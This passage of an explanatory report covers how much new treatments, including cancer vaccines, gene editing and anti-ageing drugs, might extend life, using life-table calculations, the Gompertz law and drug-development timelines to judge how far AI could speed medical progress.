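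That is 27 per cent less decline. If patients decline at a steady pace, the treated group took 18 months to decline as much as the placebo group did in 13, so the drug delayed the disease by about five months. Donanemab did about as well in a similar trial. Both drugs can make the brain swell or bleed, and three deaths in the donanemab trial were linked to the treatment. Neither trial found that the drug helped people live longer, though 18 months is too short to tell.

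Since these drugs remove most of the plaques but slow the disease only slightly, amyloid may matter mostly early on, or other processes may cause much of the damage. Drugs that work elsewhere in the body haven't helped so far. In November 2025, Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide had failed to slow Alzheimer's in two trials with about 3,800 patients.

### The most promising new approaches

#### Personal cancer vaccines

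A tumour's mutations can produce proteins that healthy cells don't have. To make a personal vaccine, a laboratory sequences the genes of a patient's tumour, and software picks the mutations that the immune system is most likely to recognise. The patient then receives messenger RNA (mRNA) that tells cells how to make fragments of the mutated proteins. These fragments train immune cells to attack any cancer left after surgery.

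Intismeran, from Merck and Moderna, is the first such vaccine to succeed in a phase 3 trial. The trial enrolled 1,137 people who had had a melanoma completely removed by surgery but were at risk of its return. All received pembrolizumab, a drug that makes it harder for tumours to suppress immune cells, and two thirds also received the vaccine. *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that after two years, 82.2 per cent of the vaccine group and 70.0 per cent of the others were alive without a recurrence. Over the whole trial, the vaccine reduced the risk of recurrence or death by 42 per cent. The groups did not differ in the first six months, while patients were still receiving their doses, but after that the risk was 58 per cent lower in the vaccine group.

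The trial has not yet run long enough to show whether vaccinated patients live longer. Melanoma kills only about 60,000 people a year, or 0.1 per cent of all deaths, so the vaccine's effect on world mortality depends on whether it works against other cancers. Steinzor reports that three phase 3 trials in lung cancer are under way, but that analysts at BMO Capital Markets warned against assuming the same results there. Melanomas usually carry many mutations, which gives a vaccine more targets.

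There is some early evidence in pancreatic cancer, which has far fewer. Rojas, Sethna and colleagues (2023) gave a different personal mRNA vaccine to 16 patients after surgery. Eight developed an immune response to it and went much longer without their cancer returning than the other eight. But the trial had no unvaccinated group, and the difference may arise because patients who respond to a vaccine are healthier.

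#### One-time gene editing for cholesterol

LDL cholesterol builds up in artery walls over decades and leads to heart attacks and strokes. Statins lower it well, but *‘An extremely exciting milestone!’* (Day, 2026) cites research showing that about half of patients stop taking their cholesterol medicine within a year. A single infusion of a gene-editing treatment could lower LDL permanently.

| Treatment | Gene switched off in the liver | People treated | Result |
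|---|---|---|---|
| VERVE-102 | PCSK9, whose protein keeps the body from clearing LDL | 35 | LDL down by 9% at the lowest dose and up to 62% at the highest |
| CRISPR Therapeutics' treatment | ANGPTL3, whose protein slows the breakdown of blood fats | 15 | LDL and triglycerides, another blood fat, down by about 50% at the highest dose |

The figures for VERVE-102 come from Day, and those for the other treatment come from Park (2026, *An Experimental One-Time Treatment for High Cholesterol Shows Promising Results*). That treatment's effect lasted at least a year, but only four people received the highest dose. In November 2026, an ANGPTL3 treatment also lowered triglycerides in people with severely raised levels (Swain, 2026, *‘We just witnessed a first’*).

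Neither trial was designed to test whether gene editing prevents heart attacks. The best reason to expect a large benefit comes from people born with an inactive copy of one of these genes. Cohen, Boerwinkle and colleagues (2006) found that Black Americans with certain PCSK9 mutations had 28 per cent lower LDL cholesterol and 88 per cent less coronary heart disease over 15 years. That is a much larger benefit than statins give for a similar reduction in cholesterol, probably because these people had low cholesterol from birth. Editing the gene at 30 might therefore prevent far more deaths than editing it at 65, when the arteries are already diseased.

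But treating healthy 30-year-olds requires very strong evidence of safety, because nobody can reverse the edit. Even if none of 35 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could be as high as 8 per cent. If the treatment killed one person in 10,000, giving it to 100 million people would kill 10,000. Kausik Ray of Imperial College London told Day that the US regulator requires 14 years of safety follow-up.

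#### Early blood tests

A tumour sheds fragments of DNA into the blood, and chemical marks on these fragments can indicate that a cancer is present and where it started. The company GRAIL tried its Galleri blood test on about 23,000 people over 50 without symptoms. Of those with a positive result, 62 per cent had cancer, and the test found 40 per cent of all cancers diagnosed within a year. But in February 2026 GRAIL announced that a trial of 142,000 people in England had missed its main goal of reducing the number of cancers found at the two most advanced stages.

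Finding a cancer early doesn't always postpone death. Suppose a woman learns of her cancer at 67 and dies at 70. If a blood test had found it at 64 and she had still died at 70, she would count as a five-year survivor without living any longer. In a British trial of 200,000 women, screening for ovarian cancer found more cancers at an early stage but did not reduce deaths from the disease. Trials of early detection therefore have to compare deaths among people who were screened and people who weren't.

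Blood tests for Alzheimer's are further along. In May 2025 the US regulator cleared one that measures amyloid and a form of the protein tau. In a study of 499 people with memory or thinking problems, 92 per cent of those with a positive result had amyloid plaques, and 97 per cent of those with a negative result did not. Such a test can't help a patient by itself while treatments are so weak. But it makes trials in people without symptoms much cheaper, because researchers no longer need to scan thousands of people to find the few hundred with plaques.

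### How to calculate the gain from removing a disease

Demographers use a cause-deleted life table to estimate how much longer people would live if one of these approaches led to a complete cure for cancer. They start with the death rate at each age, subtract the part due to cancer, and work out how many people would survive to each age at the lower rates. The method accounts for competing risks because it leaves the death rates from all other causes unchanged.

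The table below follows 1,000 people from their 60th birthday, using invented death rates.

| Age | Deaths per 1,000 a year | Of these, cancer | Alive at start | Years lived | Alive at start without cancer | Years lived without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–69 | 10 | 4 | 1,000 | 9,516 | 1,000 | 9,706 |
| 70–79 | 25 | 8 | 905 | 8,006 | 942 | 8,661 |
| 80–89 | 80 | 15 | 705 | 4,851 | 795 | 5,842 |
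| 90 and over | 250 | 20 | 317 | 1,267 | 415 | 1,803 |
| **Total** | | | | **23,640** | | **26,012** |

If the yearly death rate m stays the same for ten years, a share e^(−10m) of the group survives. For people in their sixties, m is 0.010 when cancer deaths are included, so e^(−0.10), or 90.5 per cent, of 60-year-olds reach 70. Without cancer deaths, m is 0.006 and 94.2 per cent reach 70. The calculation then repeats for each later decade, starting with the survivors of the one before.

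The death rate is deaths divided by years lived, so years lived are deaths divided by the rate. With cancer, 95.16 of the 1,000 people die in their sixties at a rate of 0.010 a year, so the group lives 95.16 / 0.010 = 9,516 years in that decade. Adding up the column and dividing by 1,000 gives a life expectancy at 60 of 23.6 years. Without cancer it is 26.0 years, a gain of 2.4.

Cancer kills 200 of the 1,000 people in this example, or 20 per cent, but removing it extends the group's remaining life by only 10 per cent. Those 200 people gain about 12 years each on average, while the other 800 gain nothing because they die of other causes.

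### Published estimates

Real life tables give similar results.

| Population | Disease removed | Gain in life expectancy at birth |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1999–2001 | All heart disease | Almost 4 years |
| United States, 1999–2001 | All cancer | More than 3 years |
| China, 2019 | All cardiovascular disease | 8.13 years |
| China, 2019 | All cancer | 2.68 years |
| Japan, 1995 | All cancer | 3.84 years (men), 2.76 years (women) |

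The American figures come from *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013), the Chinese ones from *Association of Major Chronic Noncommunicable Diseases and Life Expectancy in China, 2019*, and the Japanese ones from *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy*. China's gain from removing cardiovascular disease is so large partly because the figure includes stroke, which the American heart disease figure excludes, and because cardiovascular disease causes over 40 per cent of deaths there.

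An American had a 22 per cent chance of dying of cancer at the death rates of 1999 to 2001, so an average gain of just over three years per person means about 15 years for each person saved. *The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer* (Philipson, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that eliminating US cancer deaths for 35 years from 2030 would avert 30.7 million deaths and save 380 million years of life, or about 12 years per death averted.

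GBD counts 25 years of life lost for each cancer death worldwide. That is more than in the United States, partly because cancer patients in poorer countries die younger and partly because GBD's standard for remaining life is generous. If patients worldwide gained 15 years on average, eliminating cancer would save about 160 million years of life for each year's deaths, compared with 267 million by GBD's count.

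Actual progress has been large by comparison. *Gains in life expectancy from decreasing cardiovascular disease and cancer mortality* (Wéber, Laversanne and colleagues, 2023) covers the European Union and the United Kingdom from the late 1990s to the late 2010s. In the median country, falling death rates from cardiovascular disease added 2.26 years to men's life expectancy and 2.05 years to women's. Falling death rates from cancer added 1.02 years for men but only 0.44 for women, partly because more women were dying of lung cancer.

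### Why the gains are so small

Above about age 30, a person's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. If a cure halved the death rate at every age, a 78-year-old would have the risk that a 70-year-old has now, and people would live about eight years longer. More generally, removing a share s of deaths at every age adds about

8 × log₂[1 / (1 − s)] years.

At the death rates of 1999 to 2001, 31 per cent of Americans would die of heart disease, for which the formula gives a gain of 4.3 years. For cancer it gives 2.9 years. Both are close to the official figures. The true gain is somewhat larger for cancer than the formula suggests, because cancer kills more people in middle age, and somewhat smaller for heart disease. Dementia causes almost 4 per cent of deaths worldwide, so the formula gives less than half a year, and even that is too high because most people who die of it are very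 old. The main benefit of curing dementia would be more years with a healthy mind, which death counts don't measure.

The formula also shows that curing two diseases together adds more years of life than the sum of curing each alone. Cardiovascular disease causes 32 per cent of the world's deaths and cancer 18 per cent. Removing only cardiovascular disease would add about 4.5 years and removing only cancer about 2.3, which sum to 6.7 before rounding. Removing both would halve the death rate and add eight years, because people saved from cancer would no longer die of heart disease soon afterwards. Advanced AI that cured many diseases at around the same time would therefore add more years of life than the sum of the estimates for single diseases.

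For the same reason, the gain from curing a disease can rise as medicine improves. Beltran-Sanchez, Preston and Canudas-Romo, in *An integrated approach to cause-of-death analysis*, found that Americans lost more years of life to cancer in 2000 than in 1970, even though falling cancer death rates had lengthened lives. Deaths from other causes had fallen too, so a person saved from cancer in 2000 could expect to live longer than one saved in 1970.

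#### What if the causes are not independent?

A cause-deleted life table assumes that people saved from cancer have the same risk of dying of other causes as everyone else their age. This is often wrong, because many lung cancer patients have smoked for decades and so are also at high risk of heart disease and emphysema. In the example of 1,000 people, if those saved from cancer were twice as likely to die of other causes at each later age as the table assumes, the gain would fall from 2.4 years to 1.7.

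The assumption can also make the gain look too small. A treatment that reduced inflammation throughout the body might prevent both heart attacks and some cancers, and a table that removes only heart disease would leave out the prevented cancer deaths. Death records can't show how strongly the causes are linked, because nobody observes when a person who died of cancer would otherwise have died. Researchers can get partial answers by following patients after successful treatment and comparing their later death rates with those of similar people who never had the disease.

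### Averting a death or postponing it

Curing a patient's cancer averts a death this year, but the patient still dies later of something else. A count of deaths averted is therefore misleading over long periods.

Suppose a million people turn 60 each year in a country with the death rates in the example. A million people over 60 also die each year, 200,000 of them from cancer. If a perfect cure for cancer reaches everyone at once, deaths over 60 fall to 800,000 in the first year. But the people it saves grow older and die of other causes, so annual deaths rise to about 900,000 after ten years and 960,000 after twenty, and eventually return to a million.

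The same applies to a whole population. If births stay constant and nobody migrates, yearly deaths must eventually equal yearly births, however good medicine gets, unless people stop dying altogether. Longer lives increase the number of people alive at any time. In the example, the population over 60 grows from 23.6 to 26.0 million.

Over a century, the country would have about 2.4 million fewer deaths with the cure than without it, far below the 20 million found by multiplying 200,000 deaths by 100 years. In the hundredth year, the cure would not reduce deaths, so looking only at that year could make the cure seem useless.

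Counting years of life avoids both mistakes. In the first year, the cure gives 200,000 people an average of 12 more years, or about 2.4 million years of life. A century later, 2.4 million more people over 60 are alive than would be without it, so the population still gains 2.4 million years of life every year.

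## How many deaths are due to ageing, and could ageing be treated?

Ageing accounts for between 35 and 48 million of the world's sixty million yearly deaths, depending on the definition. Death statistics can't be used to determine the exact number, because the Global Burden of Disease study has no category for ageing and spreads deaths that doctors certify as "old age" among specific diseases. No trial has yet shown that a drug lengthens human life by slowing ageing.

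### Ways of counting

The best-known figure comes from the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2013), in *Why it is a sin NOT to strive to develop medicine*. He attributes two-thirds of all deaths to ageing, or about 100,000 a day, and around 90 per cent of deaths in industrialised countries. He defines ageing as damage that the body does to itself by operating, and that eventually leads to disease. By this definition, Alzheimer's and anything else that kills older people are late stages of ageing. In an interview quoted in Big Think's *The Future of Immortality*, he instead counts a death as due to ageing if it has a cause "that young adults rarely die of".

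These two definitions cover different people. The first includes an 80-year-old killed by a car but not a 45-year-old who dies of a heart attack, and the second does the opposite.

Under the first definition, 32.2 million people died at 65 or over in 2017, or 58 per cent of all deaths, according to *Population ageing and mortality during 1990–2017*. The share was 80 per cent in high-income countries but 27 per cent in low-income ones. A rough count under the second definition includes deaths from cardiovascular disease, cancer, chronic respiratory disease, diabetes and kidney disease, and neurological disease. These killed 40.5 million people in 2023, or 67 per cent of all deaths, which matches de Grey's two-thirds.

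Other researchers have used data to choose which diseases belong on the list. In *Measuring population ageing*, Chang, Skirbekk and colleagues (2019) looked at how often people over 25 develop each of 293 diseases and injuries. They classed 92 as age-related because the rate of new cases rose quadratically with age. In *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*, Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues (2026) sorted diseases by the harm they do at every age, including childhood. Both lists include heart disease and dementia, but they differ on many other diseases.

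| Disease or injury | Chang and colleagues | Ashwin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia and similar infections | Age-related | Infant |
| Drowning | Age-related | Infant |
| Liver cancer | Mostly age-related | Late-adult |
| Motor neuron disease | Age-related | Late-adult |
| Type 2 diabetes | Not age-related | Ageing-related |

Pneumonia is common among both babies and the very old. Chang and colleagues left children out, so they saw only its rise in later life. Moving pneumonia and other lower respiratory infections from one list to the other shifts 2.5 million deaths, or 4 per cent of the world total.

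Both studies measure healthy years lost rather than deaths. The 92 diseases accounted for 51 per cent of the healthy years that adults lost in 2017. The diseases that Ashwin and colleagues counted as ageing-related accounted for just over two-fifths of those lost by people of all ages in 2023. Both shares are lower than de Grey's partly because back pain and depression account for many lost healthy years but few deaths, and because a child's death accounts for more lost years than an old person's.

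### How the risk of death rises with age

In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that adult death rates grow by about the same percentage with each year of age. The Gompertz law is

m(x) = A × e^(bx),

where m(x) is the yearly death rate at age x, A sets the overall level and b is the speed of the rise. The rate doubles every 0.693 / b years, because 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

Death rates at two ages are enough to find the doubling time. Suppose that 4 in 1,000 people die each year at age 55 and 30 in 1,000 at age 78. The rate rises 7.5-fold in 23 years, so b = ln(7.5) / 23 = 0.088, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.088, or about eight years. If the yearly risk is 0.5 in 1,000 at age 30, eight doublings bring it to 128 in 1,000 at age 94.

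The law describes adults in safe countries best. It leaves out the high risk of death in infancy, and demographers often add a constant to the formula to account for accidents and other dangers that don't depend much on age. They also disagree about whether the rise in risk slows after 90.

A treatment that halved the death rate at every age would add about eight years of life, as the previous section explained. One that slowed ageing would instead reduce b, so the risk of death would take longer to double. In a population that follows the Gompertz law, deaths are most common at the age where the yearly death rate equals b. With the figures above, that age is 89 or 90. If a drug slowed the rise by a fifth from age 30, the doubling time would be ten years and the most common age at death would be 101. A drug that modestly slowed ageing could therefore raise life expectancy several times as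 much as a complete cure for cancer would.

If a treatment kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy in years would be 1 divided by that risk. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years corresponds to a yearly risk of about 7 in 10,000. At that risk, 94 per cent of 20-year-olds would reach 100 and half would be alive at 990.

Another way to count deaths due to ageing is to count those above the number that would occur if people never became frailer than they were at 20. In 2017, 47.7 million of the 3.8 billion people over 30 died. If their yearly risk of death had stayed at 7 in 10,000, 2.7 million would have died. The difference is 45 million, or 80 per cent of all deaths that year. This is probably the closest estimate of what a perfect treatment for ageing would avert, but it is an upper estimate because it includes people of 50 who died of tuberculosis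 or AIDS, and smokers whose lungs would have been healthy if they had never smoked.

### What eliminating ageing-related diseases would add

Ashwin and colleagues used GBD data on 304 diseases and injuries in 204 countries. For each disease, they calculated how many healthy years the average person loses to it at each age. They then rescaled the curves so that only their shape mattered. A rare disease and a common one would look the same if both mostly harmed 80-year-olds.

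The K-means++ algorithm sorted the curves into groups. It picks a few curves as starting points, preferring ones that are far apart, and assigns each disease to the nearest point. It then moves each point to the average of its group, reassigns the diseases, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Four groups were enough to describe the data well. The researchers named three of them after the stage of life at which the harm peaks. The fourth, the ageing-related group, contains diseases whose harm keeps rising with age.

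They then calculated how global life expectancy, which was 73.2 years in 2023, would change if each group disappeared.

| Group | Examples | Gain in life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| Infant | Measles, malaria, whooping cough | 3.3 years |
| Early-adult | HIV/AIDS, maternal deaths, violence | 0.8 years |
| Late-adult | Chronic liver disease, cervical and ovarian cancer | 1.2 years |
| Ageing-related | Heart disease, type 2 diabetes, dementia, prostate cancer | 17.4 years |

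Only 48 per cent of noncommunicable diseases are classed as ageing-related. The rest do most of their harm earlier in life, so "noncommunicable" is a poor substitute for "ageing-related".

People would also spend less of their lives ill. Eliminating ageing-related diseases would add 20.4 years of healthy life, three more than it would add to life expectancy. These diseases matter in low-income countries too, where a newborn can expect to lose about as many healthy years to them over a lifetime (9.05) as to infant diseases (9.03). Infant diseases still take more years from the people living there today, many of whom are children.

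#### Why people would still die at around 90

Adding 17.4 years to 73.2 gives 90.6, an age many people already reach. The gain isn't larger, even in a world without heart disease, dementia or type 2 diabetes, because the calculation leaves all other death rates unchanged, and old people are also vulnerable to diseases in the other groups. Many 90-year-olds who would otherwise have died of heart disease would still die of pneumonia or gut infections.

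So this figure doesn't limit what a treatment for ageing could achieve. A drug that kept the immune system young would also prevent some deaths from pneumonia. The 17.4 years are the gain from removing a list of diseases while people go on ageing, whereas Bostrom gets 1,400 years by assuming that they stop. Ashwin and colleagues also stress that their grouping is purely statistical. It doesn't imply that these diseases share one biological cause, or that anyone can change such a cause.

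#### Increasing returns

The more progress medicine makes against ageing-related diseases, the more each further step is worth. Ashwin and colleagues call this increasing returns. Under the rule of thumb from the previous section, removing a quarter of deaths at every age adds 3.3 years of life, removing a second quarter adds another 4.7 years, and removing a third quarter adds another 8 years.

To measure the effect on the whole world, they add up

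W(t) = Σ h(a,t) × N(a,t),

where N is the number of people of age a alive in year t, and h is their average health on a scale from 0 to 1. If diseases outside the ageing-related group became 50 per cent rarer, the gain would be about twice that from a 25 per cent reduction, as one would expect. Ageing-related diseases behave differently.

| Reduction in ageing-related disease | Gain by 2050 (25% reduction = 1) | Gain by 2100 (25% reduction = 1) |
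|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 5.9 | 10.7 |

The returns increase because people saved from one disease gain more when other diseases also become rarer, as when cancer and heart disease are cured together. Eliminating all ageing-related diseases would more than double remaining life expectancy at 70, while eliminating infant diseases would raise it by at most 14 per cent. Ageing-related diseases also tend to disable people at the same ages as they kill them, and because W multiplies people's health by the number alive, gains in health and survival reinforce each other. If 10 per cent more people are alive at 80 and each is 10 per cent healthier, the total rises by 21 per cent.

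Halving ageing-related disease would therefore bring less than half the benefit of eliminating it, only 37 per cent by 2050 and 30 per cent by 2100. In arguments about delay, someone who thinks AI will probably cure half of these diseases should count less than half the benefit of a complete cure.

### Can ageing be slowed in animals?

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Will we ever achieve immortality?*, points out that mice live for about two years and bowhead whales for centuries, although both are made of the same chemical building blocks. Evolution favours a durable body only if the animal is likely to survive long enough to benefit from it. A mouse will probably starve or be killed by a predator before it grows old, so it does better to grow and breed quickly. Bats face fewer predators and live much longer than other mammals of their size.

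Researchers have also lengthened the lives of laboratory animals. Silencing a single gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*. The effects in mice are usually smaller.

- Rapamycin, a drug that transplant patients take to prevent rejection, blocks mTOR, a protein that tells cells to grow when food is plentiful. Harrison, Strong and colleagues (2009) started giving it to mice at 600 days, roughly equivalent to 60 in a person. The age by which 90 per cent had died rose by 14 per cent in females and 9 per cent in males.
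- Senolytics kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but release substances that inflame the tissue around them. Xu, Pirtskhalava and colleagues (2018) gave very old mice two such drugs, dasatinib and quercetin, and the mice's remaining lifespan rose by 36 per cent.
- Partial reprogramming briefly switches on genes that are active in embryos, so that old cells behave more like young ones without losing their identity. Macip, Hasan and colleagues (2024) reported that it doubled the remaining lifespan of very old mice. Few mice live to that age, so even a doubling meant only a few more months.

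Metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, has lengthened life slightly in some mouse experiments and not in others.

These results may not carry over to people. Laboratory mice mostly die of cancer, which rapamycin suppresses, so the drug may do less for people, who more often die of heart disease. Humans also already live far longer than most mammals of their size, and evolution may have used some of the same mechanisms to lengthen our lives. Slowing ageing may also have side effects, Ramakrishnan writes, because some genes that protect the young against cancer contribute to ageing later on. Reprogramming can cause tumours if it makes cells too young.

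### Trials in people

Human trials have mostly been small and short. The main trial of rapamycin in healthy people is PEARL, in which 114 participants completed 48 weeks on a placebo or one of two low weekly doses. Moel, Harinath and colleagues (2025) found no effect on abdominal fat, the trial's main measure, though women on the higher dose gained some muscle. A related drug improved older people's response to flu vaccine in early studies, but a similar one did not reduce respiratory illness when Mannick, Teo and colleagues (2021) tested it in about 1,000 people over 65.

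Metformin is the only candidate with a long follow-up. Lee, Heckman-Stoddard and colleagues (2021) followed 3,234 Americans at high risk of diabetes for about 21 years after assigning them to metformin, a diet and exercise programme, or a placebo. Death rates in the metformin and placebo groups were almost identical, but the comparison is imperfect because many people in the placebo group later developed diabetes and began taking metformin too. In 2015 the US regulator accepted plans for a trial called TAME, which would test in about 3,000 people whether metformin delays several diseases of ageing at once. *Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause* describes how a lack of money delayed the trial for years. Metformin's patent expired long ago, so no company would profit from the result.

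Senolytics have done less well in people than in mice. Farr, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) gave dasatinib and quercetin to half of 60 older women for 20 weeks and found no reduction in bone breakdown. Another senolytic failed to relieve knee arthritis in 2020. Partial reprogramming is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 the US regulator allowed the Boston company Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial, in patients with optic nerve damage. The trial can test whether the treatment is safe and perhaps whether it improves sight, but not whether it helps people live longer.

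#### Biological clocks

Because waiting for people to die takes so long, researchers often measure biological age instead. They use "clocks", which are algorithms trained to predict age or the risk of death from blood proteins or chemical marks on DNA. Negrin Ochoa (2026), in *Insilico's Co-CEO Has Big Hopes*, reports on patients who took rentosertib, a drug that Insilico discovered with AI to treat the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Six protein clocks indicated that the patients had become biologically younger, by up to six years.

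But a clock that predicts deaths in the general population may not predict the effect of a drug. Lung disease itself changes proteins in the blood, so if rentosertib helps the lungs, the clocks may reflect that rather than slower ageing elsewhere in the body. Different clocks can also give different results. In a two-year trial of eating less, one clock showed ageing slowing by 2 or 3 per cent, while two others showed no change.

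Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs Insilico and co-wrote the rentosertib study, told Negrin Ochoa that it would take a decade to prove that the drug slows ageing. He also said that no drug has been clinically proven to extend life. That seems true of drugs meant to slow ageing, but it is too strong as a claim about all drugs, since blood pressure drugs and semaglutide reduce deaths among people at high risk.

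The size of trial required helps explain why. Suppose 10 per cent of a group of 70-year-olds would die within five years, and a drug lowers this to 9 per cent. A trial would need about 27,000 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The trials above each had less than an eighth of that number.

### Are gains in life expectancy coming to an end?

The demographer S. Jay Olshansky argued in 1990 that life expectancy in rich countries would soon stop rising quickly. Olshansky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, using data from 1990 to 2019 for Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. They found that gains had slowed. They concluded that no more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100, according to the abstract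 reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Life Expectancy Growth Slows, Focus Turns to Healthier Aging*.

Radical life extension here means that life expectancy keeps rising by three years per decade. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, this would require, for example, 6 per cent of Japanese women to live to 150. The longest documented life so far is Jeanne Calment's, at 122 years.

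A separate study of 23 rich countries found that no generation born after 1939 will live to 100 on average, according to La Follette School of Public Affairs' *New research reveals longevity gains slowing, life expectancy of 100 unlikely*. More than half of the slowdown in life expectancy gains comes from smaller declines in deaths under the age of five, HealthDay reports. Child deaths in these countries fell so far in the last century that few remain to prevent.

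Other evidence suggests that life expectancy is not yet close to a fixed limit. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* finds that life expectancy kept rising at a nearly constant pace in the western European regions where it was highest, by about 2.5 months a year for men and 1.5 for women. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* finds that gains slowed after 2011 in every country it studied except Norway, while progress against heart disease and cancer weakened and obesity rose. Much of the slowdown may therefore have ordinary causes that existing medicine could address. Still, even the best regions gain only one or two years per decade, well short of three.

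#### What AI would have to change

Advocates of longevity research reply that these trends reflect medicine that treated one disease at a time. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* argues that therapies aimed at ageing could do much better, and that few have reached patients yet. Olshansky's data can't refute this, because they come from a period without such therapies. In a statement quoted in *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension*, he and two other critics of anti-ageing products wrote that slowing ageing would benefit health far more than eliminating heart disease, cancer and stroke.

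De Grey thinks fairly modest treatments would be enough to start with. If doctors could repair a 60-year-old's body so well that it didn't become biologically 60 again until the person was 90, researchers would have 30 years to develop a better treatment for that person. If the improvements kept coming in time, people would never die of ageing. This is called longevity escape velocity, the point at which life expectancy rises by more than a year per year. In 2013 de Grey estimated a 50% chance that the first treatments would arrive within about 25 years.

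He considers the later steps almost certain once the first succeeds, which seems overconfident. The first treatments would repair the damage that is easiest to fix, and nobody knows what would kill people at 130. Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, notes that several estimates put the maximum human lifespan at around 150 years.

Steele also quotes Amodei's prediction that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. At the recent pace of the leading European regions, 50 to 100 years of progress would add between 6 and 21 years to life expectancy. Achieving that within a decade would be a remarkable success and would exceed escape velocity while it lasted, but it would raise life expectancy in those regions only to between 90 and about 105.

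Amodei suggests in *Machines of Loving Grace* that lifespans could double to 150, citing the near-doubling of life expectancy in the twentieth century. Zhavoronkov, whose company depends on AI, calls the idea that a doubling is close "absolute nonsense". The twentieth century is a poor precedent because much of its gain came from saving children and young adults. According to Peter Attia MD, Olshansky estimates that ending all deaths under 50 would now add only 1 to 1.5 years to life expectancy. To double lifespans, AI would have to find a treatment that stops the risk of death from doubling with every eight years of age, which no medicine has yet done in people.

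## How much faster could AI bring new treatments into use?

Faster discovery alone would shorten the path from an idea to an approved drug by about a quarter, because companies spend most of that time testing drugs in people. The much faster progress that some AI developers expect would require shorter trials too. No AI-designed drug has yet won approval in the United States, although a few have reached the last phase of trials.

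### The path to approval

Researchers usually start with a target, such as a protein that contributes to a disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. They test the molecule in cells and animals, then in three phases of human trials.

| Stage | Typical length | Share that move on | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and a molecule | 4 to 5 years | 35%, including the next stage | Mostly thinking, with many short experiments |
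| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 to 2 years | (see above) | Waiting for cells to grow and for harm to appear |
| Phase 1, safety and dose in 20 to 100 people | Several months | 70% | Recruiting people and watching for side effects |
| Phase 2, signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients | Up to 2 years | 33% | Recruiting patients and following them |
| Phase 3, proof of benefit in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 58% | Waiting until enough patients recover, fall ill or die |
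| Review by a regulator | 6 to 12 months | About 90% | Checking data and answering questions |
| Manufacture | Alongside the trials | n/a | Building and inspecting production lines |

The trial lengths and the success rates for phases 1 and 2 come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The phase 3 rate comes from Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. The FDA's phase 3 figure is 25 to 30 per cent, which is probably too low. It implies that about 6 per cent of drugs entering trials are approved, whereas Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in Drug Discovery* (2023) estimates 9 to 14 per cent. Teslo's figure implies 12 per cent.

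Wellcome also estimates that a discovery project has a 35 per cent chance of reaching trials, so companies start 20 to 32 projects for each approved drug. According to *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?*, 40 to 50 per cent of failures happen because the drug doesn't work in patients, and another 30 per cent because of side effects.

The three phases add up to seven years at most, but clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025. Much of the difference is time between trials, when companies decide whether to continue and prepare the next study. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that the median was 8.9 years in 2024, and that patient enrolment time rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months. The gaps between trials grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Drug companies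 were adopting AI during this period, so any time it saved was less than the time lost elsewhere.

### If only discovery becomes faster

Suppose a drug takes 4.5 years to find, 1.5 years to test in cells and animals, and 10 years to get through trials and review, or 16 years in all. If AI makes the first step s times faster, the total in years is

T = 4.5 / s + 11.5.

If discovery were ten times faster, the drug would take 12 years. Making discovery instant would cut that only to 11.5 years, while halving the time spent on trials and review would save five years.

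AI could also increase the number of new drugs. Companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide in 2025. If AI supplied ten times as many candidates of the same quality, companies would need ten times as many trial sites and volunteers to turn them into 790 drugs a year. Better candidates would help more, because if the chance of success in trials rose from 12 to 36 per cent, the same number of trials would yield three times as many drugs.

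A delay in AI would do harm even though drug trials take years. A drug that only AI could discover would reach patients about 12 years after AI arrived, so if AI came a year later, the drug would too. But the delay would not affect drugs already in trials, and it would matter less for drugs that human researchers were about to find. If half of the lives at stake depended on drugs already in trials, a year's delay in AI would postpone treatment by about six months on average.

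### AI-designed drugs so far

Nobody keeps an official list of AI-designed drugs, and companies use the term for anything from inventing a molecule to ranking existing ones. Haque and Sai-Palm's *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets* counts 117 "AI-enabled" treatments from 63 companies that had entered human trials. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports that 60 of these had completed phase 1 and only 8 phase 2. Other trackers count more than 170 drugs in trials, using looser or different definitions.

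#### Success rates

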